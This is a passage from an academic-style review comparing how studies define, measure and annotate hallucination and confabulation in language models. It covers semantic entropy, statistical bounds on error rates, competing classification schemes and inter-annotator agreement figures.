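2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
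3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

In the simplest version, P(c) is just the share of the sampled answers in that group. Suppose six of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, in whatever words. There are two groups, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each meant something different.

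Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks to see whether it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on exact wording. They conclude that confabulations make up a large part of the models' errors, but the evidence is indirect because the test counted every wrong answer, whether arbitrary or not. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct one.

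Semantic entropy does not measure whether an answer is true. In the sotorasib example, the six right answers come from the same unstable process as the four wrong ones, so a right answer may be little more than luck. Summarization has a similar problem when a summary adds claims that are not in the source but happen to be true. Farquhar and colleagues restrict the word "confabulation" to the wrong answers, but they measure a property of the question and the model together.

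*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in a sense close to that of Farquhar and colleagues, to mean answering without enough knowledge, with answers that vary or conflict when the question is repeated. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, instead apply "scientific confabulation" to any fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually wrong. They had a language model create examples by altering correct answers from an online science forum, for instance by replacing "your DNA" with "your RNA". Under their definition, a single swapped term is enough to make an answer a confabulation, regardless of what the model knew.

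### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim and colleagues give "confabulation" yet another definition. They take the word from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. They propose calling an LLM's confident wrong answer a confabulation if no rewording of the question brings out the right answer, and a *semantic illusion* if some rewording does. The second term comes from a well-known experiment in which researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's.

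To label a question that a model first gets wrong, they collect further answers using paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which may contain hints. They then apply the first rule that fits:

1. If any answer is right, the error is a semantic illusion.
2. If no answer is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which they do not count as hallucination.
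3. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

A single right answer therefore outweighs any number of wrong ones. More testing can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer still counts whatever the model says later. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

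The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and checked how many they needed. With about ten, the labels agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8), and further paraphrases changed little. The figures for individual questions help explain why. On the typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B, one of the two main models tested, answered correctly on about 17% of the paraphrases, or five out of 30. A random sample of those 30 has a 57% chance of missing all five if it contains three paraphrases, 11% if it contains ten and 0.2% if it contains twenty. Ten paraphrases are therefore enough to catch most of these questions, but not those on which the right answer is very rare. If only one paraphrase in 30 works, a sample of ten will miss it two times out of three.

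The rule can also mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. If a model has no idea which of four equally plausible answers is right and picks at random, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Kim and colleagues would then label its error a semantic illusion, as if the model had known the answer. They checked that their paraphrases do not make the correct answer more probable on average, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses. The answers to their questions are mostly specific names, dates and places, so luck probably matters less than it would with yes-or-no questions.

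### Three questions and two meanings of confabulation

Papers by Farquhar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which share Yarin Gal as an author, both attribute confabulation to missing or inaccessible knowledge. But their tests disagree about simple cases. In the table below, the first answer to each question is wrong, and the model then answers ten more times. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that rephrasing a question has the same effect as repeating it word for word. The answers are hypothetical, but two of the questions come from Farquhar and colleagues, who found that LLaMA 2 described a different function for the protein STARD10 nearly every time.

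| Question | Ten further answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the protein STARD10 do? | Ten different wrong functions | 2.30 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney" every time | 0 | Consistent error | Confabulation |
| What does sotorasib target? | Right six times, wrong four times | 0.67 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

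Farquhar et al. and Kim et al. agree only about the protein. Farquhar et al. would not count "Sydney" as a confabulation, because the answer is not arbitrary, but Kim et al. would, because no rephrasing corrects it. The sotorasib answers are arbitrary, so Farquhar et al. would count the wrong ones as confabulations. Kim et al. would not, because the six right answers show that the model can access the knowledge. The test by Simhi et al. would class the protein and "Sydney" questions as ignorance and leave out the sotorasib question, since the model gets it neither always right nor always wrong.

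If fabrication means content without a traceable origin, Farquhar and colleagues explain "Sydney" better. Sydney is Australia's largest city, texts mention it far more often than Canberra, and people make the same mistake. An answer that never changes has probably been learned. The sotorasib case is harder to classify. A model that gives the right variant 60% of the time has evidently learned something about the drug, since there are many KRAS variants and it gives only two. But it hasn't learned enough to choose between them, so it guesses. Neither "knows" nor "does not know" describes this case well, which is why Simhi and colleagues avoided the middle of the spectrum.

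The choice of definition also affects how a user should check an answer. Asking the same question several times reveals the problem with the protein and drug answers but makes "Sydney" look more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues' test identifies "Sydney" as a persistent error, but only if the user already has the correct answer to compare it with.

### Hedged answers

All of these tests require more than the answer itself, such as a search of the training data or repeated questioning. A reader can judge confidence from the answer alone, by seeing whether it admits doubt. Kim and colleagues include confidence in their definition of hallucination because nearly everything current LLMs write is fluent, so fluency no longer distinguishes one answer from another, and because a wrong answer stated as fact gives the reader no reason to check it.

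*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect false answers in Arabic. Annotators of HalluScore, one of its two datasets, applied this criterion by counting hedged wrong answers as errors and not as hallucinations.

In the other dataset, HalluTruthQA, annotators instead labeled a response as hallucinated if it contained even one false, unsupported or misleading claim, including a wrong date or citation next to a correct main answer. The published guidelines make no exception for hedging. Two parts of the competition combined the datasets for training, so a detector could have learned from conflicting labels for hedged errors. In the part that tested detectors on new questions, the winning system scored 0.94 on the mixed development data but 0.77 on the final test, which used HalluScore alone. The organizers attribute the drop to HalluScore's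 harder questions. The difference in how the datasets define hallucination may also have contributed, but the organizers did not test this.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a model has made something up. One HalluScore question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. The model answered "In the year 1945", and the annotators marked this as a hallucination. The answer is misleading because it accepts the false premise without comment, but the year is correct, and the wrong university came from the question. Conversely, one of the GPT-3.5 essays in Walters and Wilder's study included a note that its bibliography entries were only samples and did not represent actual sources. These references are openly made up, yet by the confidence criterion they are not hallucinations.

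How often a model hedges depends heavily on whether the user invites it to. Kim and colleagues labeled wrong answers given under two sets of instructions. The first asked only for a short answer, and the second added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know".

| Label | Short answers only | With "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
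| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

One added instruction thus removed eight out of nine confabulations. At first sight, this counts against the view that confabulation is a distinct kind of failure, because a real difference in how a model produces an answer shouldn't disappear when someone adds a sentence to the instructions.

However, the labeling rule explains much of the change. A question moves to "expressed uncertainty" if the model admits doubt even once and never gives the right answer. The original prompt and the model's answer to it are the same in both columns, so a user who asked the question that way would have received the same wrong answer, possibly with no sign of doubt. The label changes because of what the model wrote under another instruction. This fits awkwardly with a definition of hallucination as a confidently wrong response, because the definition applies to a single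 answer while the label describes how the model handles the question in general.

The result could also support a distinction based on knowledge. If a model admits uncertainty about most of the questions it never gets right, it may have some internal signal that it lacks an answer, and its confident wording may be a default that instructions can change. To establish this, the table would have to show that the model says "I don't know" less often about questions it can sometimes answer, and it doesn't. The nearly constant share of semantic illusions isn't evidence of this, because the rule lets one right answer override any number of admissions of doubt, so adding an instruction cannot lower that share. The model might have written "I don't know" just as often for those questions as for the ones it never gets right.

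The remaining 4% are perhaps the best candidates for a separate category. In these cases the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt, even when the instructions allowed it to. They are also especially hard to detect with existing methods. But they need not be inventions, because a thoroughly learned misconception such as "Sydney" would produce the same pattern.

### What researchers count and what they want to know

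Few studies separate these possibilities. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers, and the largest group (40%) defined hallucination as any factual error, however confidently the model expressed it. Another 21% used the term for output unfaithful to a given document, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated hallucination as distinct from uncertainty. Fifteen percent of the papers concluded that models needed additional knowledge to correct their errors, but most of these had never tested whether rephrasing the question would be enough.

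The 24 first authors who answered the accompanying survey seem to want finer distinctions than these definitions provide. Before seeing Kim and colleagues' categories, they chose the dimensions they considered most important for classifying hallucinations, and they could pick more than one. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, and 18 chose whether the error comes from the training data or arises while the model generates its answer. Very few chose the type of task. Most of these researchers would therefore classify an error by its cause, which can't be determined from the wrong answer or its tone.

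## The view that there is only one kind of error

Researchers draw the line between error and fabrication in so many ways that the distinction can seem not worth keeping. In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, the computer scientist Usama Fayyad calls it more precise to say that a model "made an error". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, ask what we would lose if we stopped using mental metaphors for chatbots' factual mistakes. But one could give up the word "hallucination" and still separate errors from fabrications under other names, so showing that there is only one kind of error requires an argument about the errors themselves.

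### Errors that statistics predict

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations are the errors to expect from the way developers train and test language models. The argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, because a model that never produces an invalid statement has in effect ruled out all of them. And no method can reliably tell true statements from false ones when the training data contains no information that distinguishes them.

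To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are errors picked at random. The model can serve as a classifier for this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They prove that

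err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. (The letters stand for "is it valid".)
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it classifies as valid and how often they occur in real text.

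Suppose people mention ten birthdays equally often. There are 10 valid statements and 10 × 364 = 3,640 possible errors. A model has learned eight of the birthdays, but the other two are missing from its training text. When it mentions one of those two, it picks each of the 365 dates with equal probability. A fifth of the model's statements concern the two missing birthdays, and 364 out of 365 of those are wrong, so its error rate, err, is about 0.199.

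Each guessed date has a probability of 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640. The classifier therefore rejects every statement about the two missing people, including the two true ones. Those two make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.1. The eight statements it accepts account for 80% of the model's output and 80% of real text, so δ is 0. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.1 − 10/3,640 − 0, or about 0.197, just under the true error rate.

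The model could avoid all errors by mentioning only the eight birthdays it knows. But those statements would make up 100% of its output but only 80% of real text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero, so pretraining discourages this kind of caution. The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, which they consider no more significant than people speaking one word at a time.

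The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which covers facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many were never seen. The newer theorem subtracts correction terms from this minimum. One is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples but half a point with a billion, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data.

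Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake, and guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

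On this account, an invented birthday needs no special explanation. The model lacked the information, and its training rewarded guessing.

But errors with a common statistical origin can still differ in kind, and Kalai and colleagues don't deny this. They write that "not all errors are hallucinations" and define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. That category is wider than fabrication. It includes the answers of 2 or 3 that the model DeepSeek-V3 gave in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

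Kalai and colleagues also give these errors different causes. The birthdays are arbitrary facts, so a model that hasn't seen one can't work it out. A better model could work out the letter count. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models may also repeat false statements from their training data. The remedies differ too. A web search might supply a missing birthday, which spelling out the name can't do, but they note that search may not help with counting.

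The inequality concerns only the total error rate, so it can't reveal these differences. Suppose the model in the example had confused one of the two missing people with somebody else and always gave the same wrong date for her. The error rate would still be about 20%, but half the errors would come from a consistent mix-up and the other half from random guesses. Farquhar and colleagues would call only the guesses confabulations. The proposed grading would also affect the two differently. It discourages answers the model is unsure of, but a model that is 95% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia would still say so.

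### One definition for every field

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that every hallucination is a case of inaccurate "world modeling" that the user can see, and that definitions from different fields differ only in three choices. Once a researcher has made these choices, including which "reference world" counts as true, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

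The definition works best where the reference world is completely known. In chess, for example, a program can use the board position to check a claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move. Researchers can then generate and label as many test questions as they like without human annotators.

It works less well on a hypothetical example in which a model summarizes an announcement as "A Norwegian billionaire is paying for two new pools in Reykjavik". The city council is actually paying, but that isn't in the announcement, and neither is any other information about who pays. If the reference world is the facts about Reykjavik, the claim is false and the summary is a hallucination. If the reference world is the announcement alone, the claim is unknown, so the summary is not a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues would call the summary a hallucination in either case, because the announcement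 doesn't support the claim.

This is awkward for a definition meant to include all the earlier ones. In their summary example, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the source document is complete, so anything it leaves out is false. They could reply that every source document should be treated this way, but they don't do so themselves. In another example, a model invents a capital and a population for Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved document says that Freedonia has no real capital, so they label the capital false. They label the population unknown, although the model made up both.

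A more general objection is that so broad a definition may no longer distinguish between kinds of error. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online information, complains that "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless" in discussions of LLMs. He says the word first described a strange and mostly non-human behavior. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes him, adds that people now often misapply it to any mistake a model makes.

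Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They separate hallucinations from planning errors, in which the model represents the situation correctly but acts badly, and from incentive errors, in which it may represent its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. For example, a model hallucinates if it tries to click a nonexistent "Submit" button on a web page whose button is labeled "Confirm Payment", but it makes a planning error if it correctly identifies the buttons on a page and picks the wrong one.

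The definition therefore makes a distinction, but it doesn't separate errors from fabrications. If a doctor says "fifteen milligrams", a transcript that reads "fifty milligrams" and one that reads "thank you for watching" both attribute to her words she didn't say. The definition classes both as hallucinations and has no further category to distinguish them.

The boundary with incentive errors is also unclear. Liu and colleagues say that hallucinations are errors that correspond to incorrect beliefs, but their formal test checks only whether the output contains a false claim. A wrong guess at a birthday fails that test even if the model "knew" it was guessing. They also accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Their definition therefore gives a consistent way to identify wrong outputs, but it cannot show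 that those outputs all have the same cause inside the model.

They also disagree with Kalai and colleagues here, arguing that teaching a model to admit uncertainty isn't enough. A model that doesn't know about a button on a web page might avoid a false claim by saying it is unsure what to do, but it would still fail at the task. If they are right, guessing and having a wrong picture are separate problems, which is an odd point to include in a case for a single category.

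### Different labels for the same sentence

Published classifications also disagree about simple cases, which might suggest that the categories reflect researchers' choices more than any property of the outputs. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) compares the classifications in Dušek and Kasner (2020), Ji and colleagues' survey, and Thomson and Reiter (2020). It uses a task much simpler than summarization, turning a few items of data into a sentence. The data describe a restaurant that serves Italian food at low prices.

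| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Italian restaurant | Omission | No label | No label |
| A cheap vegetarian Italian restaurant | Hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Wrong word |
| A vegetarian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic hallucination | Wrong word |
| A cheap Norwegian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic hallucination | No label |

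Each scheme rests on a different assumption about what makes an output wrong:

- Dušek and Kasner assume that the sentence should express all of the data and nothing else. They call it an omission if the data don't follow from the sentence, and a hallucination if the sentence doesn't follow from the data. "Vegetarian" and "cheap Norwegian" fail both tests, so they get the same labels, even though only the second contradicts the data.
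- Ji and colleagues ask only whether the data support or contradict what the sentence says. They can therefore tell "Norwegian" from "vegetarian", but they have no label for leaving out the price.
- Thomson and Reiter ask which piece of the text is wrong, such as a number, a name or some other word. The relation between the whole sentence and the data plays no part.

Even these labels are uncertain. Van Deemter notes that Thomson and Reiter's scheme also allows calling the vegetarian Italian restaurant uncheckable and "Norwegian" a wrong name.

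Van Deemter himself proposes more categories of error, because he thinks each scheme lumps together mistakes with different risks. He asks whether the sentence follows from the data and whether the data follow from the sentence. If neither follows, he asks whether the two contradict each other. The four outputs then get four different labels. "An Italian restaurant" is too weak, "a cheap vegetarian Italian restaurant" is too strong, "a vegetarian restaurant" is logically independent of the data, and "a cheap Norwegian restaurant" contradicts them. This is a good reply to the argument from disagreement. The schemes differ because they are based on different questions, and in these cases each question has a fairly clear answer.

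Van Deemter's analysis has no separate category for fabrication. If the system had written "The cat is on the mat", his analysis would put that sentence in the same category as "a vegetarian restaurant", because both are logically independent of the data. The two differ in what they are about, which he acknowledges classical logic can't determine. That difference matters most to translation researchers when they call the hotel sentence detached. His categories can therefore settle many disputes about labels, but they can't decide whether detached text is a separate kind of error.

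The analysis also needs an input from which the output can follow, and an open question to an LLM doesn't supply one. If all the training data count as the input, then every answer follows in classical logic, because the data contain contradictions and anything follows from a contradiction. A different logic would be needed to determine which answers the data support.

The categories are also difficult to apply to real texts. Van Deemter and colleagues tested them on advertisements, some of which contained claims the data didn't support, like "This place has an amazing atmosphere". They told annotators to overlook such claims because nobody could easily prove them false in court. Under that rule, annotators judge whether a customer could successfully complain about the output instead of whether it matches its source.

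### Errors and irregularities

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, defend the opposite view, that wrong outputs fall into two kinds. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they distinguish errors, which a user can understand as errors, from "irregularities", which are incomprehensible because they violate one of the certainties on which meaningful language depends. They propose criteria for a term to replace "hallucination" that would cover both kinds.

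Wittgenstein discussed these certainties in his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, and compared them to the hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, give the example "There exist people other than myself". Nobody normally says this or looks for evidence of it, but a remark like "There are two people in the other room" makes sense only if speakers take it for granted.

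Ariso (2019), in *Delusion Formation through Uncertainty and Possibility-blindness*, explains that people can recognize a claim as mistaken only against a background of shared certainties. If someone says that the Java Trench is in the Pacific, we know how to correct her, for instance by showing her a map. If she seriously says that she is a centaur, "mistaken" is the wrong word, because we don't know what she would accept as evidence. We understand the words in her sentence, but we can't understand how anyone could mean it.

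*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* observes that current models' errors often resemble pathological human mistakes more than everyday ones. However, it calls the resemblance to hallucinations and confabulations superficial and traces such failures to filling in gaps, which healthy perception and memory also require. The resemblance is better evidence that some errors seem alien to people than that they arise in a different way.

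Ariso and Bannister's distinction comes closest to the ones used in speech recognition and translation. Readers of a transcript assume it records something somebody said. They know about mishearings, but a doctor who finds "thank you for watching" in her notes may have no idea what to make of it. The hotel sentence could be just as baffling to someone who knows the original was about ticket prices.

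However, the match depends on what the reader sees. If a recognizer adds "thank you for watching" at the end of a real video, the phrase will seem normal, even though it has no more basis in the sound than it did in the doctor's notes. Someone who reads only the English translation will also easily understand the hotel sentence, even though it is just as detached from its source.

In summarization and question answering, the two distinctions classify outputs differently. The Norwegian billionaire is made up, but anyone can understand the claim and find out who is paying. An invented paper is perhaps the clearest fabrication, but readers know how to look it up. By Wittgenstein's standard, both are errors. An account of the "famous meeting" between Nietzsche and James Watt is invented whether or not it gives dates. Without dates, it is an error too. If it mentions that Watt died in 1819 and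 Nietzsche was born in 1844, it becomes an irregularity, or something close to one, because we take for granted that people can't meet someone born after their death.

Conversely, an irregularity need not be a fabrication. When Kalai and colleagues asked other chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", some answers were as high as 7. If a person who could read said that this eight-letter word has seven Ds, we would doubt that she meant what we mean by "D" or "seven". But the chatbots' answer plausibly comes from the way models receive text, so it is closer to an ordinary error than to an invention. Readers who know this can understand the answer more easily, which suggests that whether an output counts as an irregularity depends partly on who is reading it.

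Applying Wittgenstein's idea to machines raises a further problem. Ariso explains that if someone seriously denied a basic certainty, all her other judgments would also come into doubt. This is a sensible way to treat a person, whose grasp of simple things supports her grasp of harder ones, but a poor guide to an LLM, which can miscount the letters in a word and still answer much harder questions correctly.

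## Whether human judges agree on where the line falls

Some of the best evidence that people can recognize a fabrication comes from translation. Guerreiro and colleagues had two professional translators independently label the same 400 machine translations and measured their agreement (kappa) on each label. Agreement was 0.89 for translations fully detached from the source and 0.86 for repetitive ones, but only 0.45 for strongly detached translations, which keep a fragment of the source, and 0.42 for wrong names and dates. It was 0.73 for omissions and 0.62 for whether a translation was correct at all.

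The two translators therefore agreed more about whether a translation was unrelated to its source than about whether it contained a mistake. This is one reason to treat fabrication as a separate kind of failure. It is easy to judge that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" does not translate a German sentence about mobile phones, but whether a clumsy translation counts as "correct" depends on how strict the judge is. Repetition is even easier to spot. In one output, two consecutive sentences give the film director Murnau's birthplace as Murnau, Germany, which looks wrong even to a reader who knows no German.

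The translators agreed less when only part of a translation was unrelated to its source, as with "I look forward to seeing you every day!" They had to decide how much of a sentence must be unrelated before the label applies, and they often decided differently.

The low figure for wrong names doesn't fit this explanation, because a wrong name is an ordinary error in this scheme and should be easy to check. The translators could give one output several labels, so perhaps they disagreed about whether a sentence that was entirely wrong also contained a wrong name, but Guerreiro and colleagues don't say.

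These kappas also rest on very few cases. If the 400 translations had the same mix as the full sample of 3,415, about 14 were fully detached and 10 or 11 strongly detached. For a rare label, kappa roughly measures how much the two annotators' cases overlap, so the translators probably agreed on 12 or 13 fully detached cases and about five strongly detached ones. Changing a single verdict would move the lower kappa, 0.45, by roughly a tenth. The gap between 0.89 and 0.45 is probably real, but the exact values are too imprecise to tell us much.

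### The figures side by side

Most of the other agreement figures come from datasets described in earlier sections, but one comes from Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*. They gave a language model arguments for and against a controversial proposal, such as legal abortion, and asked it to write a neutral answer using all of those arguments and no others. They count an argument the model added as a hallucination and one it left out as a coverage error.

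| Study | What the judges decided | Statistic | Value | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Is the translation fully detached? | Kappa | 0.89 | 2 |
| | Is it repetitive? | Kappa | 0.86 | 2 |
| | Is it strongly detached? | Kappa | 0.45 | 2 |
| | Does it have a wrong name or date? | Kappa | 0.42 | 2 |
| Barański and colleagues | Does any of the transcript match nothing in the recording? | Cohen's kappa | 0.87 | 2 per recording, from 10 |
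| Atwany and colleagues | Is the transcript a hallucination? | Raw agreement | 0.71 | 2 per transcript, from 20 |
| Maynez and colleagues | Is each word of the summary faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic? | Fleiss's kappa | 0.67–0.73 | 3 |
| | Is a hallucinated summary true? | Fleiss's kappa | 0.88–0.91 | 3 |
| Bao and colleagues | Is the summary consistent or unwanted? | Alpha | 0.748 | 2 or 3, from 11 |
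| | The same, with benign additions counted as consistent | Alpha | 0.679 | 2 or 3, from 11 |
| | The same, with "questionable" as a third class | Alpha | 0.58 | 2 or 3, from 11 |
| Chang and colleagues | Does the answer add an argument? | Alpha | 0.60 | 5 per answer, from 10 |
| | Does it omit one? | Alpha | 0.73 | 5 per answer, from 10 |
| *LongNovel* | Does the summary contain a hallucination? | Not named | 0.902 | 2 |
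| | Does it contain a fabricated event? | Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 2 |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScore | Does the answer present something false as fact? | Cohen's kappa | 0.94–0.98 | 2 |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluTruthQA | Does the answer contain any false or unsupported claim? | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 2 |
| | What broad type of hallucination is it? | Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 2 |
| | What narrow type is it? | Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 2 |

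Ranking the studies by these values would be misleading. The kappa of 0.45 for strongly detached translations is lower than the raw agreement of 0.71 on transcripts, but strongly detached translations are so rare that the two translators must have given the same answer for about 97% of the outputs. A raw agreement of 0.71 is equivalent to a kappa of 0.42 if both annotators call half of the transcripts hallucinations, and to only 0.09 if both call 80% of them hallucinations. Even two values of the same statistic are hard to compare when people labeled single words in one study and whole summaries in another.

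### Bad outputs and invented ones

Many of these figures measure how well people can tell a bad output from a good one, which is a different skill from telling a fabrication from an ordinary error. For example, HalluTruthQA's yes-or-no label covers every false claim, so two annotators who both notice a wrong date will agree on "hallucinated" without considering whether the date was fabricated.

SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM, two competitions in which teams test their hallucination detectors on shared data, also don't separate invented content from mere mistakes. As Alansari and colleagues describe them, SHROOM (2024) asked teams to detect outputs that were fluent but wrong in meaning, in translation, paraphrasing and definition writing. Writing "Hanover" for "Hamburg" would count. Mu-SHROOM (2025) extended the task to 14 languages and asked teams to locate the hallucinated part of an output, which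 is a stricter test than a yes-or-no judgment.

Atwany and colleagues' study comes closer to testing whether people agree on the line between error and fabrication. Its annotators saw only transcripts with a word error rate above 60%. Most of these were wrong in some way, so the annotators could not agree just by noticing errors. Two people judged each transcript, and they disagreed about 29% of the time. If the reported agreement score is raw agreement, as the paper describes it, this is a weak result.

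Barański and colleagues found much higher agreement, a kappa of 0.87, on a question that also required annotators to separate inventions from mishearings. Their guidelines explained the difference with examples and told annotators to judge by sound alone, which is probably easier than considering meaning as well. The material also differed. Over half of the hallucinations in HALAS came from each system's ten most common phrases, and annotators need little judgment to tell that nobody said "thank you". The same rule would be harder to apply to passages like "What about Erasmus?" for "probably I had asthma".

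Maynez and colleagues had annotators label each word of a summary as faithful, intrinsic (distorting the article) or extrinsic (adding to it). Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73 depending on who or what had written the summary. These figures don't separate disagreement about whether a word is supported from disagreement about whether an unsupported word distorts the article or adds to it. Only the second kind bears on the difference between slips and inventions.

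Annotators of HalluTruthQA agreed slightly less on the type of hallucination than on whether an answer was hallucinated at all. Since the dataset separates incorrect values from invented content, this is fairly good evidence that trained people can make that distinction. However, they judge an error by its appearance in the text, which doesn't show whether the model made it up.

### Borderline summaries

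Bao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how doubtful cases affect agreement between annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 when they counted only the labels "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when they merged benign additions with consistent content, and to 0.58 when they made "questionable" a third class. Krippendorff's convention allows tentative conclusions from 0.67, so only the first two values pass, and just barely.

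Bao and colleagues see the drop as a sign that the borderline cases are real, but vague labels would also produce it. "Questionable" is especially hard to agree on because annotators must predict whether other people would disagree. Bao and colleagues accept that the field needs a better classification.

The figures also depend on the rule that the worst label an annotator gives to any passage becomes her verdict on the whole summary. Suppose a summary of the Reykjavik announcement swaps the numbers of pools opening and closing and adds that a Norwegian billionaire is paying. One annotator marks the swapped numbers as unwanted but misses the billionaire, and another does the reverse. Both verdicts are "unwanted", so they count as full agreement in alpha, even though the annotators marked no words in common and one found what looks like a slip while the other found an invention.

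The rule can also exaggerate disagreement. Two annotators may agree about five passages in a summary, but if one of them marks a sixth as unwanted, their verdicts differ. Longer summaries give them more chances to differ this way.

### What raises the figures

Agreement in the table is highest for the two HalluScore annotators. Alansari and colleagues report that they compared each answer with a verified answer and supporting evidence, and that their kappa was between 0.940 and 0.977 for each of the 17 models. An annotator who has the right answer can judge a different one without relying on opinion. The guidelines require a harder judgment only when a model hedges, because the annotator must then decide whether a wrong answer admits enough doubt to count as an error instead of a hallucination.

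A similar contrast appears within Maynez and colleagues' study. After identifying the hallucinated summaries, they asked annotators whether these were true and let them use Wikipedia and Google. Agreement rose to between 0.88 and 0.91. Annotators can look up whether London had a mayor of a certain name, but to decide whether an article supports a word, they have to judge what a reader may infer.

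Training matters as well. Maynez and colleagues put their annotators through two pilot studies. Guerreiro and colleagues tested the applicants, hired the two best, gave them three one-hour tutorials and answered their questions throughout the work. Dale and colleagues went furthest, requiring a score of 96% on a 15-item test. If each item counted equally, only a perfect score would pass, since one mistake would lower the score to 93%. Candidates who failed received detailed feedback and could try once more, and if they failed again, the agency had to find someone else.

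Screening annotators with tests is a sensible way to get careful work, but it also removes people who would draw the line elsewhere. *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues' dataset, provides no way to measure this effect, because one translator annotated each output and a second reviewed the labels. A reviewer may accept a doubtful label that she would not have chosen herself, so the two judgments are not independent and cannot be used to calculate an agreement score.

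Researchers also remove unclear material before anyone measures agreement. Barański and colleagues had annotators discard unsuitable recordings. Bao and colleagues found in a pilot that their annotators didn't know enough about European sports to judge many of the summaries, and that some passages contradicted themselves. They dropped these passages, and later others with stray captions and advertisements. This filtering improves a dataset for training or testing detectors, but it also means that the agreement figures describe the cases people can judge and leave out the doubtful ones, where the line may be hardest to draw.

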